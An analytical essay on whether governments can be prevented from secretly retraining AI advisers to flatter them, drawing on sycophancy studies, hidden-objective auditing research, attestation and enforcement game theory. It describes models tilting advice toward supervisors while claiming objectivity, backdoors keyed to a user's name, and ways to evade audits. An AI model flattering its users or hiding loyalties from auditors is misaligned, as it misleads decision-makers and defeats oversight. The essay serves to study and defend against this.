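# Who can stop a government from retraining its AI advisers to please it?

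## What is a candor protection, and why is a government hard to hold to one?

Governments have begun to use AI systems as advisers that summarise reports, compare options and draft analysis for officials' decisions. Like human advisers, these systems can tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A candor protection is a law, contract term, institution or technical measure meant to keep an AI adviser saying what the evidence supports, even when its user would prefer something else. Some of these protections bind the company that builds the adviser, but it is much harder to bind the government that uses it.

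Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI adviser that drafts a weekly assessment of economic sanctions against a hostile neighbour. The sanctions are the government's favourite policy, but the drafts keep reporting that the neighbour has found new buyers for its oil, its leaders are no weaker, and the sanctions are failing. The agency's director sets up a classified programme in which engineers retrain the model on several hundred old assessments, rewritten to conclude that the sanctions are working. From then on the drafts report progress. Ministers read them and continue the policy, and nobody outside the programme knows that the model has been retrained.

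The case is invented, but its parts exist. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI "coworkers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes how the agency had by then used AI to write an intelligence report with no human involvement. Seven technology companies have agreed to let the US military run their AI on classified systems, according to the Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). The Pentagon has also discussed secure sites, open only to cleared staff, where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder.

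### Candor, accuracy, neutrality, refusal

An adviser is candid when its reports follow from the evidence it has, regardless of whom they please or annoy. It can fail to be candid by leaving out facts as well as by stating falsehoods. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's published rules for its models, which treat concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering a user. For example, a sanctions assessment can lose its candor if the paragraph on oil sales is removed, even if every remaining sentence is true.

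A candid adviser can still be wrong. The sanctions adviser might weigh everything honestly and fail because its sources were poor. After the retraining, it might be right by luck if the neighbour's economy happened to collapse. American intelligence agencies treat candor and accuracy separately in their rules for human analysts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, requires analysis to be "independent of political consideration". It covers accuracy under its own heading, which also tells analysts not to avoid hard judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong.

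Neutrality also differs from candor. The White House budget office (OMB) told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to write two principles into their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty where information is incomplete, comes close to candor. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of a dogma. A model could be neutral between parties and still mislead by giving the claim that sanctions work as much space as the evidence that they don't. A candid finding can also look partisan merely because one party is associated with the policy.

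Candor also has little to do with refusing to help. AI companies' usage policies list what customers may not do with their models, and a model may decline a request that breaks those rules. The sanctions adviser could draft the legal orders for the next round of sanctions without objection and still report that the last round failed.

Candor can also fail without retraining. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found, across eight leading models, that giving a model a supervisor was enough to tilt its recommendations toward that supervisor's interests, and that the models often presented these recommendations as objective. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) sketches the same failure in government, in which an AI detects a policymaker's preferred strategy and suppresses the counter-evidence. A government has good reason to want that defect fixed, whereas the director in the sanctions case chose to make the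 adviser less candid and has reason to hide it.

Human analysts already have candor protections. A 2004 act of Congress, quoted on the intelligence agencies' page *IC Analytic Standards*, requires that someone be responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and "independent of political considerations". *What They Want to Hear*, by the former CIA analyst Julia Curlee (2026), says that candor is "a structural achievement" and that analysts deliver bad news because the standards require it, an ombudsman protects them and their careers do not depend on the answer. Having no career to threaten doesn't make an AI adviser easier to protect, because retraining replaces its judgment directly. Curlee recounts how in Baghdad in 2005 a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks an hour before briefing the president. She printed the slides, and two decades later she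 published the story. A retrained model doesn't remember what it used to conclude, so the only witnesses to the change are the people who retrained it.

### Secrecy, appointments and the plea of national security

Classification is a government's legal power to restrict information to people it has cleared. In the sanctions case, it keeps people without clearance from learning of the change. American officials classify information under the White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official with the authority to classify must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, be able to identify or describe the damage, and fit the information into a listed category. The list includes intelligence activities and methods, which would easily cover a programme for training an intelligence agency's model.

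To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know". A few senior officials can restrict exceptionally vulnerable information further by creating a special access program, open to a small number of people. In the most sensitive of these programs, an agency head can limit access by the Information Security Oversight Office, the government's classification watchdog, to its director. If a journalist requests records whose existence is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm that they exist.

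The same order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. On its face, that covers the sanctions case. But the ban depends on the classifier's motive, and an official can usually cite a second, respectable one, such as protecting the agents whose reports the rewritten assessments draw on. People who already hold the information may challenge its classification, and the order promises them an impartial review without retribution. Outsiders can also request a review, but only of records they know enough about to ask for.

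An analyst inside the agency can object, but the people who review the objection are not independent, because the government appoints them. Appeals over classification go to a panel whose members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice and a few other offices. The heads of those bodies choose the members, the president picks the chair, and the panel's stated purpose is to advise and assist the president. A complaint about slanted analysis goes to what Curlee calls "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", an ombuds who is independent on paper but reports to a deputy director in ODNI.

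The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that testing of government AI has the same problem, because every institution now placed to evaluate the government's models is inside the executive branch. The foundation notes that outsiders can test the commercial versions, but that is little help with a version that exists only on a classified network. Even if appointees are honest, the government's power to appoint them takes away outsiders' reason to believe them.

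A government can escape the remedy by invoking national security. Even if an engineer leaked the sanctions programme and an honest inspector confirmed the leak, somebody would still have to order the old model back. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks writes in *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt published by the Miller Center, that national security cases seldom reach judges, and that judges defer to the executive when they do. Officials can also rule out a remedy in advance by writing exemptions into the rule. An agency can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation of OMB's two principles, but the principles do not bind national security systems, where OMB merely encourages agencies to apply them. The principles are also enforced against the vendor, so if an agency retrained its own model to flatter it, the agency would have to bring the complaint against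 itself.

These details are American, but every state with an intelligence service has the three powers in some form. Semafor noted that Britain's MI6 was using AI by 2024. States differ in how much a court or parliament can see despite these powers, and in a country with neither an independent judiciary nor a free press, the powers would meet little resistance.

### Why a government needs to be able to retrain its advisers

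There is a serious case for leaving this control with the government. If the sanctions fail, voters can remove the ministers who imposed them, but not the model or the company that trained it. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, rests on that idea. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, describes its chain of responsibility as running from the American people through the president to the soldier, and adds that experts of both parties have argued for this for years. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling or materially modifying a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.

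Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract limits. He held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). Ellis, at the CIA, warned against "the whims of a single company". From their standpoint, a candor protection written by a company is another way for unelected people to decide what the government hears.

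A flat ban on retraining would preserve whatever errors an AI adviser arrived with, including any that favour its maker. Finke and Casper found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. Instructions and filters can fix some faults, but removing a bias that came from training may take more training. The Foundation for American Innovation wants an evaluator outside the executive branch, but still accepts that any administration should review the models it deploys. A Hegseth memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* orders the Pentagon to set benchmarks for objectivity and to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. ODNI's standards warn human analysts against clinging to old judgments when new developments call for a change, and an AI adviser has to be able to change too.

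The argument from accountability is much easier to answer than the argument from error. A minister who answers to voters needs the power to overrule the adviser, but it doesn't follow that the minister needs the power to make the adviser agree. Voters can judge the sanctions policy only if a record survives of what ministers knew, and the retrained adviser produces a false record. Horowitz sees a related weakness in NSPM-11, whose framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

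### Correction or corruption

If the original model in the sanctions case really had been biased, because it had learned to trust the neighbour's published trade statistics and discount agents' reports of shortages, the rewritten assessments would have corrected a real error. An outsider would still have seen the same secrecy and the same swing from failure to progress. Even the paperwork could match, since a director who only wanted good news would also write that the model had a bias against sanctions.

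Something close to this has happened to reports written by people. On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 of the agency's reports. The CIA (2026) announced that they had failed to be "independent of political consideration", a phrase from the analytic standards. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds written over a decade, and an internal review under Ellis agreed. The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026) reports that President Trump had named new members of that board a year earlier, including a former Republican congressman and the wife of one of his advisers. On the day of the order, Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected that a politically appointed body appeared to be dictating what analysis is acceptable (*Senate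 Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

So Ratcliffe defended the act and Warner condemned it by appealing to the same standard. The CIA released redacted versions of three of the 19 reports, which anyone can read and judge, but the public has to take somebody's word about the other 16.

It would be a mistake to treat every charge of bias as a pretext. Curlee believes that the administration is punishing dissent, and still grants that Ratcliffe's review of an older assessment, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, found real faults, among them a rushed timetable and the inclusion of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, expects that even an honest house-cleaning by a later government would look like revenge. (Betts does not call the contest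 a draw, and judges that abuses on the Trump side far outweigh the analysts' lapses.)

Telling whether retraining corrected a model or corrupted it mostly requires evidence about how the change came about, including who asked for it, on what grounds, and whether anyone dissented. It also helps to know whether the model now does better on old questions whose answers have since come in, including ones where the better answer is unwelcome. Curlee wants Congress to demand a written rationale for any recalled report, to send it to the intelligence committees and to preserve dissents, "so that directors may overrule their analysts, but not in the dark". A candor protection for AI advisers could plausibly work the same way. The government would stay free to retrain, but it would have to keep the old model and its reasons for retraining where somebody else could examine them, though in a classified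 programme the government also decides who that is.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks describes this predicament as one black box inside another. The outer box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from the public and, to a large extent, from Congress and the courts. The inner box is the AI system, since its users and even its programmers generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. A government lawyer can ask a policymaker what considerations went into a decision, but it is much harder to learn which factors shape a model's output or what data a contractor trained it on. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of the book, Patel points out that Congress may not even know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report. Deeks expects "double unaccountability" because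 secrecy already makes it hard to trace who is responsible for an error, and the chain of people who develop and train an AI system makes it harder.

None of this requires bad faith. Deeks argues at Just Security that secrecy breeds sloppiness and groupthink even among officials who mean well. The sanctions case is worse in one way, because the retraining also misleads people inside the outer box, including ministers with every clearance. But it is easier to oversee in another way. Deeks would have Congress borrow from its reporting rules for covert action, and Patel replies that those rules presume discrete, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. A retraining is a discrete action with a date and an order behind it, so a legislature could define which retrainings must be reported to it.

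Deeks relies on what she calls secrecy surrogates, people and institutions that can see some of what the public can't and press the government on the public's behalf. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, executive branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Deeks adds foreign allies, states and localities, and technology companies, which have some leverage over the government because they hold information or infrastructure it needs. She also asks agencies to explain their use of AI to the public, but Patel is not optimistic that they will, because they tend to be secretive.

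An enforcer is any person or body that can detect a breach of a candor protection or penalize the government for it. Enforcers fall into five groups. The first is the other branches of the state, where legislatures can pass laws and withhold money, and courts can issue orders. The second is auditors, who test the systems or investigate the agencies. They include inspectors general, who work inside American agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The third is whistleblowers from inside the programme, who could include the engineers who retrained the sanctions adviser. The fourth is AI companies, which build the models and negotiate the terms on which governments use them. The fifth is other countries and international bodies. For example, an ally that receives the sanctions assessments could ask how the agency produced them, or stop relying on them.

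## How could a government change what its AI adviser says, and could outsiders tell?

In the sanctions case, the director chose retraining as the way to get agreeable drafts. Retraining is laborious because it takes engineers, computing time and a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government has at least four other ways to change what its AI adviser says, and one person can carry out some of them in a few minutes. Each method leaves different evidence, and a rule that covered only retraining would miss the others.

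| Route | Who must take part | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on officials' approval | Officials who rate or rewrite drafts, engineers, and whoever holds the weights | An order, the ratings or rewritten drafts, training logs, new weights |
| Changed instructions | One administrator | A text file, and its earlier versions if the system keeps them |
| Filtered source material | Whoever manages the adviser's document feed | Access settings and search logs |
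| Choosing the most agreeable version | Officials who run a trial, and a supplier with several versions | Trial scores and a decision |
| Switching supplier | Contracting officials and a new company | Contracts, payments and a disappointed company |

A government needs a copy of its AI adviser's weights to retrain it without outside help. A state that rents a foreign company's model over the internet usually has no copy, so it needs the company's help. But any state can download an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights, and retrain it without asking anybody.

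Instructions are much easier to change. Most advisers run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave a single model different system prompts, without changing its weights, and had it answer factual questions while a simulated user pushed for other answers. Its accuracy was 81.9% when the prompt put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special prompt, and 8.7% when the prompt put agreement first. An administrator could change the prompt before a briefing and restore it before an inspection.

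A government can change what its AI adviser says without altering the model, by filtering the documents it receives. The general who deleted Curlee's graph in Baghdad had to do it in front of her, but an official could keep the same graph out of an adviser's document feed with no analyst in the room. The adviser would still be candid and would pass a test of candor, since its reports would follow from the evidence it had, but its drafts would mislead ministers.

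The last two routes look like ordinary purchasing. An official who tries three versions of a model and keeps the one the staff like best may only want a good product. Switching supplier is more conspicuous, but the threat of it can be enough to make a company change its model. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that AI companies depend on the executive branch for contracts, chip export licences and security authorisations, and that such firms learn to anticipate what an official wants. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. If a company retrains its own model to keep a customer like that, there may be no government order for outsiders to find.

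### What approval does to a model

The best-known case of approval making a model more sycophantic was an accident. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

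OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its own tests. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reaction. It noticed the fault within days from early usage and feedback, changed the system prompt as a temporary fix, and restored the previous version in about 24 hours.

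A classified adviser would lack most of what made that recovery possible. It would have few users, and if it was trained on their approval, they would be the people least likely to complain. Restoring the old version would also require someone to have kept a copy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when approval has this effect. They start from an idealised form of the training, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose that every answer either agrees with a user's false belief or corrects it, and that the model used to agree with probability p. The change in that probability is then

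p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose m₁ is 1.6 times m₀. A model that agreed with the false belief 10% of the time would now agree about 15% of the time. One that agreed 50% of the time would go to about 62%, and one that agreed 1% of the time would barely change. So approval does the most damage where the model was already unsure, and much of what an intelligence agency asks about is uncertain.

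Shapira and his coauthors tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the top-scoring answer out of several increased agreement even without retraining, while on the others it reduced agreement. Choosing among versions of an adviser by their approval ratings would plausibly work the same way.

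They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this, but the situation of officials rating their own adviser closely fits that description.

There is good evidence that approval isn't the main source of sycophancy in ordinary models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on people's preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The result may not carry over to larger models, and many of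 the example answers came from other AI systems that had themselves gone through preference training.

This is not much comfort in the sanctions case, where the engineers trained the model on rewritten assessments. That is supervised fine-tuning, the stage Yang and colleagues found more important. Their result also means that an adviser may already be sycophantic when the government receives it, so an enforcer who finds sycophancy still has to show that the government increased it.

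Officials may not prefer a flattering adviser. In two studies with about 400 participants, Naveed and Fain found that people rated an accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than sycophantic or unmodified ones, and trusted it less than the unmodified one. They rated the sycophantic assistants no higher than the unmodified one. In a 1,500-person experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people who used an extra-sycophantic assistant found it less useful and less enjoyable than the normal one. None of these studies involved ministers. If officials respond similarly, retraining on their ratings would be more likely to make a blunt adviser less blunt than to make it grovel, and the milder change is also harder to notice.

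More reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann also found that talking to their normal assistant moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it still supplied facts and counterarguments they had missed. This happened even though the assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. The 54 other models they compared were about as sycophantic on average. Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened the effect. So a moderately sycophantic adviser may still do officials some good, provided its drafts keep the kind of unwelcome arguments that the director's retraining removed.

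### What auditors have managed to find

An outsider who suspects a change can test the model. In a black-box audit the tester sees only the model's answers, while in a white-box audit the tester also has the weights or the training data. The usual evidence that this access matters is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

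*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that could only query the model failed. But that is only one team's failure, and the experiment can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. In the sanctions case the data would be enough, because anyone who opened the folder of rewritten assessments would see what the retraining was for.

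AuditBench tests the question on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. It uses 56 versions of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The agent questioned each version, could use various tools, and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one that gave the model many openings of raw text to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that inspected the model's internal workings helped on some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

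So the case for white-box access is weaker than the 2025 experiment suggests, at least for access to the weights. The agent never saw the training data. Two of the AuditBench behaviours are close to what a government might want. One is deferring to users even when they are wrong. The agent identified this in 17 of 64 runs using chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could read transcripts from another automated auditor. The other is giving only positive feedback to one company's researchers while treating everybody else normally, much as an adviser might flatter only the director's staff. The agent rarely found this by chatting. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions of the model, because the model kept writing users who worked for the company.

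Versions that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A government that trained its adviser on rewritten assessments would be using demonstrations. The investigating agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then had the strongest training against confessing. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably do better, but a government that wants to hide a change can also train its adviser harder against discovery.

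Other evidence is less favourable to black-box testing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team searched ten models for those that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough, though the exercise was too small to yield a detection rate. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to secretly serve a particular person or group and to evade black-box audits.

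*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, ranks such changes by how hard they are to detect. A systematic political bias is fairly easy to detect, because a tester can ask about politically sensitive topics repeatedly. A backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger appears, is harder to detect, and a model that schemes on someone's behalf without any trigger is the hardest. The sanctions adviser's bias is fairly easy to detect, because it gives the same slanted answer to anyone who asks about the sanctions. If the engineers had made it give that answer only to ministers, it would have had a backdoor, with the minister's name as the trigger.

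They define integrity as a model being free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The director's retraining was authorised but secret, so it would still violate integrity under this definition. Yet their list of likely attackers consists of foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists, and doesn't include the government itself. They want independent oversight to guard against "domestic capture" as well as foreign influence, but most of their recommendations rely on the government to defend the models. Those defences would help an honest government, but they depend on the government not being the one making the secret change.

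### How many questions would a test need?

Suppose an auditor has both versions of an adviser and suspects that retraining raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 10% to 15%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size (the test's power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of questions for each version:

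n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 200 questions per version. An auditor can run 680 questions in an afternoon, and asking both versions the same questions would usually reduce the number needed. The questions must differ from one another, though, because an auditor would learn little more from 680 rewordings of one question than from the first few.

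The test questions also have to cover the subject that was changed. If the engineers changed only what the adviser says about sanctions, and sanctions make up 2% of a general test, only about 14 of the 680 questions would be about sanctions. Even if the adviser went from 10% to 100% sycophantic on that subject, the overall rate would rise only to 11.8%, and detecting that would take about 4,700 questions per version. An auditor who knew to ask about sanctions could detect the same change with about five questions per version. This is one reason a leak or a required report is so valuable to a tester, even if it identifies only the subject of the retraining.

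These calculations hold only if the auditor tests the same version of the adviser that ministers use. If the agency hands over the old version, asking 68,000 questions instead of 680 still won't reveal anything about the one in use.

Researchers have studied the same trick among companies that sell access to models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that advertise one model and serve another, possibly a retrained variant of the first. To detect the swap, an auditor generally needs something to compare the served model against. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for instance, assumes that the auditor has a faithful copy of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that swap models for only some requests, which no single response can reveal. It measures how unlikely the advertised model would be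 to write each response, and looks for individual responses that remain unusually unlikely under any of the provider's ordinary settings.

A government could send auditors' questions to the original adviser and ministers' questions to the retrained one. The methods for auditing commercial models work only on responses the auditor can collect, and an outsider can't collect any from a classified network. If the adviser began as an open-weight model and one of its drafts leaked, outsiders could at least compare the draft with the original model's responses.

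### Fingerprints and attestation

A hash can show more directly that somebody has changed a model. It is a short string computed from a file using a standard formula. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a different one. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, so a government could publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking periodically that the model in use matches a reference hash.

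Suppose the intelligence agency had given a parliamentary committee its adviser's hash when the adviser went into service. After the retraining, an inspector with access to the servers could compute the hash again, see that it no longer matched, and ask for the order behind the change. Banerjee and Aarne also propose that several people authorise each new deployment, and that a log record who approved it, what tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave. With both the hash and the log, an inspector could begin to judge whether the retraining had corrected the adviser or corrupted it.

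A hash of the model's weights can't show by itself whether an agency has retrained its adviser to please it. The hash also changes when the agency makes an honest repair or compresses the weights to run on cheaper machines. A matching hash doesn't rule out tampering either, because the agency can change the model's instructions or filter its sources without changing the weights. The agency could also publish a hash of its system prompt, but a hash of a document feed that changes every day would be much less informative. The inspector also has to trust whoever computes the hash, since a dishonest agency could compute it from the old file while serving the new model.

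Hardware attestation, described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), is meant to close that last gap. Some processors have a protected region that even the machine's operating system can't read. The processor computes a hash of what the operator loads into that region, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The person checking sends a new random number that the report must include, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

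*Attestable Audits* (2025) builds an audit on this. The test runs inside the protected region, which holds the model, the test questions and the testing code, and the signed result goes into a public registry. A user can later verify that the model answering them is the one that passed. This would defeat the swap. In the sanctions case, it could help the people the director most wanted to mislead, because a minister's own computer could check that each draft came from the registered version.

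*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that all testing and everyday use have to happen inside the protected regions, which slows the computing enough to limit the method to a few critical systems. A government's sanctions adviser might well qualify as one.

Neither technique can show that an adviser is candid. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the protected region will run whatever code it receives. If the agency registered the retrained sanctions adviser, every draft would have a valid signature and still reach the same false conclusion. An adviser that was sycophantic from the start would also have a perfect record. A minister can use attestation to confirm which model wrote a draft, but somebody still has to test whether that model is candid.

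Both techniques also depend on access to the machines. An inspector checking a hash must be able to read the weights on the server. Attestation doesn't require a visit, but the random number has to reach the processor and the signed report has to come back, and on a classified network the government decides what goes in and out. The government also decides whether to buy suitable processors and whether every copy of the adviser runs on them. Better cryptography wouldn't change this in any country. But a law could require the report on a fixed schedule, so that a missing report would be a breach that outsiders could see.

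## Can a rule bind a government that appoints the rule's enforcers?

Even if outsiders notice that a required report is missing, somebody still has to act, and in most states the government appoints the inspector, the prosecutor and often the judge. Appointing another official to watch them doesn't solve the problem, because the government would appoint that official too.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz distinguishes a legal game, which contains only the moves the rules allow, from a true game, which contains everything the players can do, including breaking the rules. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves in the true game are less attractive than the legal ones. In the sanctions case, a legislature might require the director to register each retraining and keep the old model. In the true game, the director can also show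 the inspector the old version, classify the order, or have the inspector replaced.

Hurwicz thinks rules can be enforced without an endless chain of guardians. Some rules need no guardian, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit when spikes there slash the tyres of anyone who tries. Hardware attestation works in a similar way, but the government it would constrain chooses whether to install it. Some officials, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, are honest and powerful enough to stop misconduct below them. Voters can also act as the top guardians by removing supervisors who tolerate corruption, but they can't punish a retraining they never hear about.

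Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes the guards honest. It is much less likely to work if one person can fire all three.

Enforcers can also act out of self-interest. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials caught them in a sting. The officials were not elected, but the sting advanced their careers. Self-interest was enough because the people they exposed didn't control their promotion. But an inspector who exposes the sanctions programme may well be exposing the person who decides whether the inspector keeps the job.

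### How the English Crown lost control of its judges

England faced a version of this problem in the seventeenth century, when its kings wanted to borrow money and lenders had no way to make them repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year in 1617, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628, under his son. A king had good reason to repay if he expected to borrow again, but he cared much less about future loans when he was fighting for survival, usually in a war.

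The courts were little help, because the king could dismiss judges at will. The Stuart kings dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against them. When the ordinary courts resisted, the king could change which court had jurisdiction by proclamation, and he eventually won in the Star Chamber, a higher court under his influence. A government can do something similar today by using classification to move a dispute about an AI adviser to a panel it controls.

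After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled new taxes and gained the right to audit how the government spent them. The Crown still appointed judges, but they kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament removed them. So enforcers can bind the government that appoints them, provided it can't also dismiss them or send the case elsewhere.

North and Weingast add that Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king because it had already removed two. The new king also gained from the bargain, since Parliament gave him enough revenue to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take both changes as evidence that lenders came to trust the government's promises.

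The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh dispute that reading in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved with Dutch rates, which English reforms can't explain. So trust may take decades to follow a change in the rules, if the change causes it at all. The account of how the Crown controlled its judges doesn't depend on interest rates.

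A ruler may even choose to be bound. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader is tempted to cheat his supporters once they have done their work. If he accepts a court of supporters that could bring him down, he can recruit more of them, because they have a reason to believe his promises.

By the same logic, a government might accept a rule protecting its AI advisers' candor so that allies and voters would believe its assessments. But lenders know when a king has missed a payment, whereas readers of a slanted assessment may never find out that it was slanted. As long as the retraining stays secret, the government can break the rule and still be believed.

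### Agreeing that a breach has happened

Parliament could threaten the king because its members acted together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats getting people to act together as the central difficulty in restraining any ruler. Citizens have to agree on which acts are breaches and expect one another to respond.

A simplified version of his game, with invented payoffs, has two blocs in a legislature. The government can survive with the support of either one, so it restores the old adviser only if both challenge the retraining. If the retraining stands, each bloc loses 3 because it votes based on false assessments. A bloc that challenges loses 1, whether or not the challenge works. The opposition's payoff comes first in each cell.

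| | Governing party challenges | Governing party stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition challenges | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| Opposition stays quiet | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

If both blocs challenge, neither gains by backing out, since −1 is better than −3. If both stay quiet, neither gains by challenging alone, since −3 is better than −4. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each bloc expects of the other. If a bloc thinks the other will challenge with probability q, challenging is worthwhile when

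q × (−1) + (1 − q) × (−4) > −3, which means q > 1/3.

Now suppose each bloc thinks there is a 50% chance that the retraining corrupted the adviser and a 50% chance that it repaired a real bias and did no harm. The expected harm falls from 3 to 1.5, so a bloc has to be more than 2/3 sure that the other will join in before it challenges. If a bloc puts the chance of corruption below 1/3, challenging isn't worthwhile even if the other is certain to join. Each bloc also knows that the other has the same doubts, so it is less likely to expect support. To avoid a challenge, a director therefore only has to keep the blocs unsure whether the retraining was proper.

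The government can also make the blocs' interests differ. Suppose the governing party gains 1 from the retraining because its voters like the sanctions. It then does better by staying quiet whatever the opposition does, and the opposition stays quiet too because it would have to challenge alone. The governing party might still help if the game repeats. Joining the challenge leaves it 2 worse off today (−1 instead of +1), but having the opposition's help later would leave it 2 better off each time a government misled it. To join, it has to expect more than one such occasion and believe that the opposition would help in return.

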